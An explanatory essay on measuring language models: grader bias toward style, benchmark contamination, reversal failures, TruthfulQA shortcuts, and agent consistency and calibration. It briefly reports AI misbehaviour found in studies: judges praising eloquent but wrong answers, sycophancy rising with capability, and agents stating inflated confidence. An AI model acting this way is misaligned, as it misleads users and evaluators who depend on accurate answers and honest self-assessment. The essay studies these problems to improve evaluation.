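A language model used as a grader can recognise that "elevation" and "relief" mean the same thing here, but style can still influence it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five models compared pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. On a scale where zero means no preference, four of the models favoured markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o favoured it by 0.10. The order of the answers had an effect of at most 0.04. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Better readability is therefore unlikely to explain most of the models' preference, although 30 pairs is a small sample.

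Stronger graders seem harder to mislead with extra words. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested this by adding harmless padding to answers, and measured a bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. However, reversing the order of two answers still changed 14.7% of one MiniMax model's verdicts.

These experiments vary style while keeping the facts fixed, so they do not show whether style can outweigh a factual error. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested this on reward models, which developers use as graders when training other models. They paired right answers with subtly wrong ones and wrote each answer in three styles that differ in length and formatting, which gives nine combinations per pair (*Patterning in Practice*, 2026). In the hard combinations, the wrong answer is longer or more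 heavily formatted than the right one. The best reward models chose the right answer in these combinations only 46.6% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

This is stronger evidence than a preference for markdown, because the graders had to choose between style and correctness. But the test also covers code, mathematics and safety, so the figure does not measure factual judgment alone. Reward models built since 2024 may also do better.

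Graders can also overlook changes in content even when style is not a distraction. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports that Chen and others (2026) found that graders can fail to respond to edits that should change their verdicts. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises a study by Wu and Aji in which graders favoured eloquent but less accurate answers and then justified their choices by praising the writing.

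### Which remedies work

Giving the grader a reference answer is the best-supported safeguard. Steyvers and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human scoring on 336 trivia questions and found 97% agreement. If the human scores are right, style could have distorted at most 3% of the verdicts. Longer answers are harder to grade. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on Korean statutes, a grader with official answers agreed with people 88.3% of the time. Most of its wrongful rejections were of answers that gave more detail than a brief official answer. It also accepted generic answers that left out a necessary name, such as the name of the responsible ministry. A reference therefore needs to specify which details are required and which are optional.

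Hiding the author's name takes little effort and seems worthwhile. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) matched texts for quality and varied the label that named the author. The label shifted the average rating by 0.47 points in an analysis that excluded two undiscerning graders, while the actual author made no significant difference. But the author's style remains after the label is removed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) estimates that familiarity with a model's style accounts for about 1% of the variation in reward models' rankings on average, but 4% to 16% for some individual models.

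A more thorough form of blinding is to rewrite all the answers in the same style. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a model first answers the question itself, then rewrites both candidate answers in the style of its own answer, so that they differ only in their essential content. The evidence that this helps is indirect. Graders do badly when style favours the wrong answer, so removing the difference in style should help. But the rewriting model could correct a mistake or introduce one, so an evaluator would have to compare the claims before and after rewriting.

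Statistical adjustment can control for style without rewriting the answers. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a method that estimates how much length and markdown affect a grader's choices and removes that effect from the models' scores. Telling a model to write in more detail had raised its score, and the adjustment cancelled this advantage. The adjusted ranking had 98.6% agreement with a human ranking adjusted in the same way. The human ranking measures what people prefer, so this agreement doesn't show that the method finds the most truthful model. If longer answers were more accurate on some test, the adjustment could remove part of a deserved advantage.

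Using several graders helps less when they make the same errors. If three graders are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when their errors are identical. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that taking the median verdict of several graders did not clearly beat the best single grader on any of its tests. On 83 questions where another grading system, Jev, was confidently wrong, the median verdict of three language models repeated the error 82 times. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but adding graders would not reveal that either.

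Graders also differ in strictness. *LEXam* (2025), a test built from law exams, found GPT-4o more generous than Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it recommends taking the lowest score that any grader gives. This should let fewer false answers pass, but it should also cause more true ones to be rejected. It doesn't catch errors that all the graders share.

A human audit of a sample can detect such shared errors, provided the auditors check sources. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment would have been poor auditors, because a confident tone misled them too. The sample also has to be large enough. If auditors disagree with the grader on 10 of 100 answers, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. An overall rate can also hide a bias, since all 10 disagreements might concern false answers in polished prose. Auditors should therefore draw separate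 samples of polished and clumsy answers and report the grader's errors in each.

### Separating truth from fluency

The clearest way to measure the influence of fluency is to write every answer in four versions: true and polished, true and clumsy, false and polished, and false and clumsy. An evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Write a true answer to each question, then make a false version by changing one fact.
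2. Write both versions in polished and in clumsy prose, with the same claims, expressed confidence, formatting and approximate length.
3. Have experts who check sources confirm that the change in style did not alter any claim.
4. Have other raters confirm that the polished versions are more fluent.
5. Show each grader only one version of each answer, chosen at random and without its author's name, and ask whether it is true.

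The fourth step needs raters who ignore accuracy. The instructions for a fluency grader in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) are a suitable template because they state that a factually wrong sentence can still be fluent.

RM-Bench comes close to this design, but its graders choose between two answers. A grader that always picks the better one might still accept both when grading them separately. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) sets out one comparison between plain and formatted versions of a true answer, and another between a true and a false answer. These comparisons test style and truth separately, so they cannot show whether style makes falsehoods harder to detect.

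Suppose the experiment gave these invented results for the share of answers that a grader accepts as true:

| Content | Polished | Clumsy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 95% | 80% |
| False | 40% | 15% |

True content raises acceptance by 60 points, averaged over both styles, and polish raises it by 20 points, averaged over true and false content. The gap in acceptance between true and false answers is 55 points in polished prose and 65 in clumsy prose, so polish also makes this grader slightly worse at telling them apart. A grader that judged only truth would accept the same share of answers in both columns.

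A bias of this size could reverse a ranking. Suppose one model writes polished answers that are true 70% of the time, and another writes clumsy answers that are true 75% of the time. The grader would accept 78.5% of the first model's answers and about 64% of the second's, so the less truthful model would score nearly 15 points higher.

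## Experiments on memorisation: what a correct answer shows

A model can draw on different kinds of memory to answer a question correctly. Suppose a test asks where the band Oasis played its first gig, and a model names the Boardwalk club. The model may know the fact, which is what a knowledge test is meant to measure. It may instead remember the question and answer from a copy of the test in its training data. This is called contamination, and it is a fault in the test because the score no longer indicates how well the model would do on other questions. Or the model may have the fact only in the form in which it read it, so that it can say where Oasis played its first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

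A single correct answer looks the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers look for traces of the test in the model or its training data, or change the question so that one kind of memory no longer helps.

### Looking for traces of the test

The most direct method is to search the training data. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, searched two large public collections of web text for items from seven benchmarks. People judged that 23 of a sample of 100 items had a match in the collections. TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, overlapped considerably with the web text, partly because much of its content comes from Wikipedia. An overlap is contamination only if the web page copies the test item, because models ought to learn facts from pages that state them. Outsiders can't search most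 models' training data for such copies because most developers don't publish it.

Deng and colleagues therefore also tried masked-option guessing, which needs only access to the model. The evaluator shows a multiple-choice question with its correct answer, hides one wrong option and asks the model to supply it. Since there are usually many possible wrong options, an exact match suggests that the model has seen the item. MMLU in the following results is a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and word overlap is the ROUGE-L score on a scale from 0 to 1:

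| Model | MMLU, exact match | TruthfulQA, exact match | TruthfulQA, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 52% | 12% | 0.46 |
| GPT-4 | 57% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Mistral-7B | 1% | 15% | 0.61 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 2% | 0.14 |

As a check, Deng and colleagues trained ChatGPT on the MMLU test questions, and its exact matches rose to nearly 100%. This shows that the method detects heavy contamination, but not how often it gives a false positive. Some hidden options are easy to guess. In one question, the task was to pick the option that is not a non-state actor threatening the United States. The answer was China, and ChatGPT correctly supplied the hidden option, "Drug traffickers". A person who had never seen the test might well guess it too.

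*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) provides the missing comparison by applying the method to newly generated questions, which no model could have seen. Models still guessed a small share of the hidden options correctly, probably from patterns in the visible ones, but they guessed substantially more on existing public tests. The results for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on MMLU are therefore good evidence of contamination, while exact matches of 10% to 15% on TruthfulQA are much weaker evidence.

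Word overlap is even weaker evidence of memorisation on TruthfulQA. Deng and colleagues removed questions with similar options from the other tests but not from TruthfulQA, where many wrong options paraphrase one another, so a model can come close to the hidden option by rewording a visible one. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) nevertheless treats an overlap above 0.4 as a sign of contamination, and therefore lists Google's Gemma 7B as contaminated on TruthfulQA.

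A variant hides a word in the question, such as "fortune" in "Where did fortune cookies originate?" Anthropic's Claude Instant supplied the hidden word in 22% of TruthfulQA questions, and in 42% when the prompt included the web address of the item's source. A web address often contains the subject of the page, so some of the hidden words were probably in the address, and the increase may not all come from memory of the test.

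The method can also miss contamination. Deng and colleagues found that most of the other open models they tried gave the correct answer instead of the hidden wrong one, regardless of the instructions, so a low score may only mean that a model did not follow the instructions.

Other detectors have produced mixed results. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the published order of a test's questions than to shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the test file should show no systematic difference, so the evaluator can set the rate of false alarms in advance. This method found little evidence of strong, widespread contamination in four public models, though it would probably miss questions that appeared singly on different web pages. *PaCoST* (2024), which compares a model's confidence on paired questions,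 found signs of possible contamination in at least one model for each of the six benchmarks it examined, including TruthfulQA. According to *Towards Data Contamination Detection for Modern Large Language Models* (2024), researchers have validated many detectors only on traditional benchmarks, which are easier than those developers use for their best models.

Contamination does not always raise scores. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found contamination of 1% to 47% across six multiple-choice tests. Contamination generally raised accuracy significantly on ARC and HellaSwag but had little effect on MMLU.

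To measure how much contamination has inflated a score, an evaluator can write new questions to the same specification and compare the results. But the new questions may be harder. An older model, trained before either set existed, can help to estimate the difference in difficulty. Suppose it scores 60% on the old questions and 55% on the new ones, while a recent model scores 80% and 65%. The new set seems to be about 5 points harder, which leaves 10 points of the recent model's 15-point drop unexplained, and contamination is the obvious candidate. This estimate assumes that the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points, which may not be true.

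### Replacing the correct option

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, changed the test so that a memorised answer would no longer help. They replaced the correct option in each question with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They did this with MMLU, which is public, and with UNED-Access 2024, a set of university entrance questions that nobody had published. Some of the results in English were:

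| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | Private set, original | Private set, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

Across all models, accuracy fell by an average of 57% of its original value on MMLU and 50% on the private set. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take the larger fall on the public test as a sign of contamination. But if contamination were the main cause, accuracy on the private set should have fallen far less than it did. Even the 7-point difference could have another cause, since the two sets cover different subjects at different levels.

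GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9%, whereas random guessing among four options would get 25%, so a lack of knowledge alone can't explain its score. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from their training text that "none of the others" is usually wrong. Avoiding that option would lower a model's score even if it had learned the subject well.

The change can also make the answer key wrong. Consider the question "Which of these countries has the most people: India, Norway, Chile or Ghana?" If "None of the other answers" replaces India, the correct answer becomes Ghana. A filter that only removes questions with options such as "all of the above" would keep this one.

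The paper's abstract also states that accuracy fell further on questions in their original language than on translations, which would be another sign of memorisation. However, the paper's averages show slightly larger falls on the translations. On MMLU, accuracy fell by 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish translation, and on the private set it fell by 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English translation. These differences are too small to support either conclusion.

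The experiment is better evidence about how models answer than about contamination. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, the two models trained to reason before answering, kept most of their accuracy, probably because they considered each option in turn. All the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and later ones may well do better.

### Facts that work in one direction

Reversing a question tests whether a model can recall a fact in a form other than the one that appeared in training. Berglund and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A, and named this the reversal curse. This may be because a sentence such as "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" trains a model to predict the club after the band, but not the band after the club.

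The reversed question is fair only if it is a valid inverse of the original, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that swapping A and B does not always produce one. "Oslo is a city" is true, but a model that answered "Oslo" whenever it was asked to name a city would not be showing better knowledge.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how far this problem persists in more recent models. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways:

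1. They gave the model the article's text up to the relevant name and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about the missing name. A fact counted as *encoded* if more than half of the model's gradable replies to either task were correct.
2. They asked four questions without the article, two in the original direction and two reversed, each pair in different wordings. A fact counted as *known* if the model passed the same threshold on all four.

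GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but when they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. These errors differ from those covered by Kalai and colleagues' theorem about arbitrary facts, which concerns facts missing from the training data.

Some of the failures come from the order in which a question presents a fact. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the article's order and 74% when the question reversed it. Letting the model reason first reduced the gap from 9 points to 2. Rewording a question without reversing the order had no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons.

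Rarity affected Gemini 3 Pro's recall of facts more than its encoding of them. The model had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. But it could recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. On an ordinary test, all these failures would look like missing knowledge, and a developer might respond by training a larger model on more data. Calderon and colleagues argue that it would often be more useful to improve the model's access to facts it has already encoded.

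They also found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the model could choose from a list. They conclude that models hold the association in both directions but fail to retrieve it in one. This doesn't quite follow, because a list allows the model to work forwards. If "Oasis" is one of the options, the model can recall where Oasis first played and check whether that matches the place in the question. A model with the fact in only one direction could pass this way, and reasoning before answering an open question might help for the same reason.

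Training experiments support this more cautious reading. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) found that the failures come mainly from the order of words in the training text, not from an inability to understand inverse relations, and that they largely disappear when the text contains both orders. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined training methods that reduce the problem by having models predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The models seemed to store the two directions separately rather than as a single fact. A correct answer in one direction is therefore weak evidence about the other, even in a model that usually gets both right.

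### Shortcuts in TruthfulQA

A model can also answer correctly without remembering anything about the subject, if the options give the answer away. In *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, showed that this was possible on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. One question is about the meaning of the song "Puff the Magic Dragon". Two of the four options are that it is about smoking weed and that it is about smoking marijuana. These mean the same thing, and only one option can be correct, so both must be wrong.

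Another trick is to pick the option that differs most from the rest. Turner estimated that this alone would get 73% of a sample of 256 questions right, compared with 22% for random guessing. He estimated that using both tricks could reach 79.6%, but this may be a slight overestimate because Alex Cloud later pointed out a logical flaw in the first trick. Gemini 1.5 Pro got about two-thirds right by applying the tricks without seeing the questions. GPT-4 had scored about 60% at its release.

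The weakness arose because people reused the answers for a purpose they did not suit. As Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) explain in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, the test began as a set of open questions, and its designers wrote many paraphrases to give graders plenty of reference answers. The original multiple-choice version compared the probabilities of separate answers, but later users began to show models all the options at once, which made the tricks possible.

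Evans and Lin, who had helped to create the test, released a two-option version with Chua. The wrong option states the relevant misconception and, where possible, matches the right one in length and format. They argue that models had not relied much on the shortcuts, because a model that used the extra options as clues should have done worse without them, and nearly all models did better.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because guessing is right half the time with two options and only about a fifth of the time with the full list. Suppose a model scores 80% on both versions and guesses at random whenever it can't identify the answer. It must identify the answer to 60% of the questions with two options but 74% with the full list. The extra options could therefore have helped a great deal without raising the score. A more direct check is to hide the question, as Turner did, and see whether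 a model still beats guessing. If it does, that would show that the model can use the shortcuts, though not that it uses them when the question is shown.

Some clues may remain in the new version. *judging by the cover*, a web page about surface clues in the test, reports that 25% of true answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. If the two answers' openings in each pair were independent, someone who picked the answer opening with a negation whenever only one did, and guessed at random otherwise, would get about 60% right.

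### Truthfulness and general capability

A new model may score higher on TruthfulQA because it is more capable, not because it is more truthful. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how closely capability and TruthfulQA scores are related. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, put them on a common scale and calculated the weighted total that captured the most variation between models. They used this total, which accounted for about 71% of the variation, as a capability score. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

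Scores on multiple-choice TruthfulQA had a correlation of 0.81 with general capability. Capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general capability at least as closely as many tests designed to measure only that. Its correlation with training compute was 0.83. A developer could therefore expect a better score from a larger model without working on truthfulness. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety.

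Truthfulness and capability could still be different properties despite the correlation. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a model cannot pick the true answer without knowing something about the subject. The multiple-choice format probably strengthens it by giving the model little opportunity to abstain. In AA-Omniscience, which allows abstention, larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

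Evans, Chua and Lin offer another explanation. They think the score depends on both background knowledge and what they call a truthful orientation, which developers can train into a model after pretraining. If every developer did this equally well, the remaining differences between models would come mostly from knowledge, and the correlation would be high even though the training had worked. They point out that base models score well below chat models of similar capability. This gap is a good reason to think that training after pretraining affects TruthfulQA scores in a way that capability does not explain, although such training may also make models better at answering questions in general.

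The choice of measure also matters. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between accuracy and one measure of calibration error, but 0.96 between accuracy and the Brier score, which many researchers also use to measure calibration. The Brier score averages the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes, so it improves both when a model gets more answers right and when its confidence becomes more realistic. More capable models tended to do worse on a test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer (the correlation with capability was −0.67).

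These results come from models available in 2024, and nobody seems to have published the same calculation for TruthfulQA with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which compared 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests with the same label ranked models consistently, but safety tests with the same label did not. The paper does not treat this inconsistency as proof that the safety tests are bad, since a concept such as safety may have several distinct parts. Still, a finding about TruthfulQA may not apply to another test of "truthfulness". *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) notes, for example, that results on the MASK benchmark showed no correlation between honesty and general capability.

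Correlations from a few models can also be badly wrong. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), the correlation between two measures of agent safety was −0.64 with 7 models but +0.02 with 18. Ren and colleagues' estimate of 0.81 is steadier because it uses 26 models, but a sample of that size is still compatible with true correlations from roughly 0.6 to 0.9. The range may be wider because models from the same family are not independent.

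### Private, dated and generated questions

The simplest protection against contamination is to keep the questions secret, but outsiders then cannot check the answer key. This matters because outside checks of TruthfulQA and SimpleQA found likely errors in both. The questions also do not stay fully secret, because an evaluator who tests a commercial model usually has to send them to its developer's servers. Publishing a sample, as Artificial Analysis did with 600 of its questions, lets people judge the style and quality of a test, but the published questions soon become useless for scoring. An independent auditor could check the rest under a promise of confidentiality.

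Evaluators can also ask about events that happened after the model's training data ended. The model can't have memorised the answers, but it can't have learned the facts in training either, so these questions only measure how well it searches, or whether it abstains when it has no search tool. The questions must also constantly be replaced, and *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes existing tests of this kind as difficult to maintain.

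New questions about old facts avoid this problem, and a program can write many such questions. KGHaluBench picks people, businesses, paintings and other subjects at random from a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them. The model must then write a short overview of each subject, including three particular facts. Since every run can use different questions, memorising an earlier set helps little.

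The drawback is that one run may be harder than another. Robertson and colleagues therefore estimate the difficulty of each question and adjust the model's accuracy accordingly. Their estimate combines the popularity of the subject, based on page views, links and similar statistics, with how often models get that kind of fact right. The adjustment makes runs easier to compare, but the final score then depends on the difficulty estimate as well as the answers. If the estimate is wrong for some kind of subject, a model that is given many questions of that kind will get an unfair score. An evaluator can reduce this risk by giving every model the same new questions and discarding them afterwards.

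None of these remedies works well for common misconceptions. People often repeat such misconceptions in writing, so the training data already contains them, and usually their corrections too. Even if a test designer rewords the question, a model may answer correctly because its training data included a list of popular myths, and still be no less likely to repeat an error that nobody has yet corrected.

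## Repeated and reworded questions: measuring consistency

A correct answer may also be luck. A model with a 60% chance of getting a question right will usually pass when an evaluator asks once, but a user who asks the next day may well get a wrong answer. Evaluators can measure this variation by asking the question several times or rewording it.

The variation can be large enough to change which models look best. *Beyond accuracy* tested twelve models as tools for medical assessment, giving each the same work three times. Several models were flawless when they completed the task but failed entirely on at least one run. The study also cites a re-evaluation of leading models that compared rankings from a single run with the majority result of three runs. In 83% of cases, the single run reversed the order of at least one pair of models.

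### Steady and unsteady success

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten tasks many times, and each succeeds on 70% of its attempts. The first agent always passes the same seven tasks and fails the other three. The second has a 70% chance of passing each task on every run.

Rabanser and colleagues capture this difference with a measure they call outcome consistency. They run each task K times and calculate p, the share of runs that succeed. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is 0 when every run ends the same way and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half the runs succeed. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives the score for one task:

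1 − p(1 − p)/0.25 = (2p − 1)²

Outcome consistency is the average of these scores over all tasks. For the first agent, p is either 1 or 0, so every task scores 1. For the second, every task scores (1.4 − 1)², or 0.16.

Another approach is to count a task as passed only if all k runs succeed, which has a probability of p^k when the runs are independent. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting results in this all-of-k form. Some evaluators instead count a task as passed if at least one run succeeds, which can make an unsteady agent look very good:

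| Measure | Same seven tasks | 70% chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.16 |
| At least one success in five runs | 70% | 99.8% |
| Five successes in five runs | 70% | 17% |

A programmer who can test each attempt automatically and keep one that works should prefer the second agent. An airline that needs to handle every refund correctly the first time would probably prefer the first agent, whose failures it can anticipate.

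Outcome consistency treats repeated failure the same as repeated success, so an agent that fails everything scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues intend their measures to be independent of accuracy, but this one still partly depends on it. An agent with an average accuracy of A cannot score below (2A − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy but 0.64 at either 90% or 10%, so very weak agents get fairly high scores because they fail nearly every time.

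The estimate is also too high when there are few runs. Consider a task that an agent passes half the time, for which the true score is 0. Five runs can't split evenly. Two or three successes give a score of 0.04, one or four give 0.36, and none or five give 1. Weighting these scores by their probabilities gives an expected estimate of

(20/32 × 0.04) + (10/32 × 0.36) + (2/32 × 1) = 0.2

In general, if the true consistency is C, the expected estimate from K runs is C + (1 − C)/K. With five runs, the second agent would score about 0.33 on average instead of 0.16. An evaluator can remove the bias by multiplying the estimate by K, subtracting 1 and dividing by K − 1. Rabanser and colleagues use five runs and the uncorrected formula, so their scores are probably too high for inconsistent agents. The bias should not change the ranking on average, because it shrinks the differences between agents'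 scores by the same proportion.

### Measures of confidence

Repeated runs show how often an agent fails but not whether it gives any warning. For that, an evaluator needs the agent's stated confidence c on each task and the outcome y, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Rabanser and colleagues use three measures:

- For the *calibration error*, the evaluator groups tasks by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the share of successes in each group, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the groups.
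- The *Brier score* is the average of (c − y)².
- *Discrimination* is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Evaluators usually count a tie as half, so uninformative confidence scores 0.5.

Lower is better for calibration error and the Brier score, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract both from 1 so that higher is better throughout. Suppose three agents each get seven of ten tasks right:

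| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 95% on every task | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.5 |
| 95% on successes, 75% on failures | 0.26 | 0.17 | 1 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not help a user find its three failures. The third agent has the worst calibration error, but a user who rejected everything below 80% confidence would remove every mistake. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures, and it ranks the third agent first. Exaggerating confidence does not improve the expected score, because an agent with a 70% chance of being right scores best on average by stating 70%.

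### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require an assistant to browse the web, read files and reason in several steps, and the 26 error-free airline tasks from τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers then changed the conditions in three ways:

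1. GPT-4o wrote five rewordings of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of a hurried user.
2. A program made tool calls fail at random, for example by timing out.
3. Another program changed the format of data and tools, such as the names of fields and the way dates were written.

They measured robustness as accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Their overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and one minus the Brier score. Consistency here also covers whether an agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. They report safety separately because averaging would hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

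Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score tends to improve with accuracy, so the overall score would probably have improved somewhat even if nothing else had changed, which makes the small gain more striking.

Outcome consistency remained low across all models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to approach a task and therefore vary more between runs. But smaller models may also have failed more tasks on every run, which raises the consistency score. The researchers offer this second explanation for why some models were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. Comparing small and large models with similar accuracy would help separate the two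 explanations.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. This variation may not matter if the result is right, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit. Costs also varied considerably, particularly on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Anthropic's Claude models did best, but nearly all the agents were still severely overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. The improvement on τ-bench was of limited use, because discarding the least confident answers raised accuracy only modestly, and only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

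Most models performed well when formats changed and when tools failed, but the tool-failure test may have been very easy. The researchers set the chance of a fault at 20% per call, but their published pseudocode retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would then return a fault to the agent. If the experiment ran this way, the high scores are weak evidence that agents can handle unreliable tools.

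The study also used only one agent design for each test, and another design could produce a different pattern. With 26 τ-bench tasks, the standard error of an average consistency score can be as high as about 0.09, so modest differences between models on that test may be due to chance.

### Wrong answer keys and the effect of capability

Errors in an answer key can make an agent look less accurate and less calibrated without changing its measured consistency. Suppose an agent solves the same 90 of 100 tasks on every run and always reports 90% confidence. If the key is wrong for ten of the tasks it solves, its measured accuracy falls to 80% and it appears overconfident by 10 points. Its measured consistency stays the same because the key marks the same ten solutions wrong each time. On τ-bench, too, removing the faulty tasks improved calibration more than anything else but did not reliably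 improve consistency.

Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to remain far from perfect for the foreseeable future, because researchers keep designing harder tasks as models improve. This is their response to the objection that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway.

The objection has some force as accuracy approaches 100%. Under the formulas, an agent that is right 99% of the time must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, so agents at that level can differ only slightly in consistency. But if each request has an independent 99% chance of success, the agent will complete 100 requests without a failure only 37% of the time. Whether 99% is close enough to perfect therefore depends on how often people use the agent and how serious a failure would be.

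### Randomness at temperature zero

A setting called temperature controls how often a language model picks a token other than the most likely one. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but results still varied from run to run.

One reason a model can answer the same question differently is rounding, which makes a total depend on the order of addition. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that handles many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. Such a small difference changes the model's choice of token only when two tokens are almost equally likely. But an agent may write thousands of tokens during a task, and a single different token can lead it to run another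 search or call another tool.

The test environment can also vary between runs. Web pages may change between two runs of a GAIA task, and the customer's messages in τ-bench may differ because a language model writes them.

Reasoning models do not let users set the temperature, so the researchers ran them at their default settings. Some of the variation in their results may therefore come from random token sampling, which makes comparison with the other models slightly unfair. This may partly explain why reasoning models, though more reliable overall, were not significantly more consistent on τ-bench.

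A temperature of zero also differs from how people use many systems. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that agents sometimes need a higher temperature to reach their best accuracy, in which case these results would overestimate their consistency.

### Reworded instructions

Small changes in wording had large effects on older models. Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2023), in *The language of prompting*, wrote 550 prompts that asked for the same thing with different grammar, and tried others that used synonyms. When Meta's OPT model with 30 billion parameters judged whether film reviews were positive, its average accuracy was 82% for prompts with "may" and 66% for prompts with "might". Training a model to follow instructions did not always solve the problem. On one set of reviews, a version of OPT with this training was right 96% of the time when the question was in the past or future tense,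 but 90% when it was in the present tense.

Leidinger and colleagues found no general rule for choosing a good prompt. Accuracy had no clear relationship with a prompt's length, how common its words were or the probability the model assigned to it. A test that uses one fixed wording may therefore favour whichever model that wording suits.

Newer models are more consistent but still imperfect. In Rabanser and colleagues' experiment, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench when GPT-4o reworded the task, but several lost a great deal on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks have few valid sequences of actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, while the same misreading in one of GAIA's open web searches can send an agent in a completely different direction.

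Their measure of robustness can also miss inconsistency because it compares averages. If an agent passes six of ten tasks in the original wording and a different six after rewording, the ratio is 1, although most of the results may have changed. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, avoid this by requiring a model to succeed on every version of a task. They built ten related prompts for each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, which have requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words, and tested 46 models.

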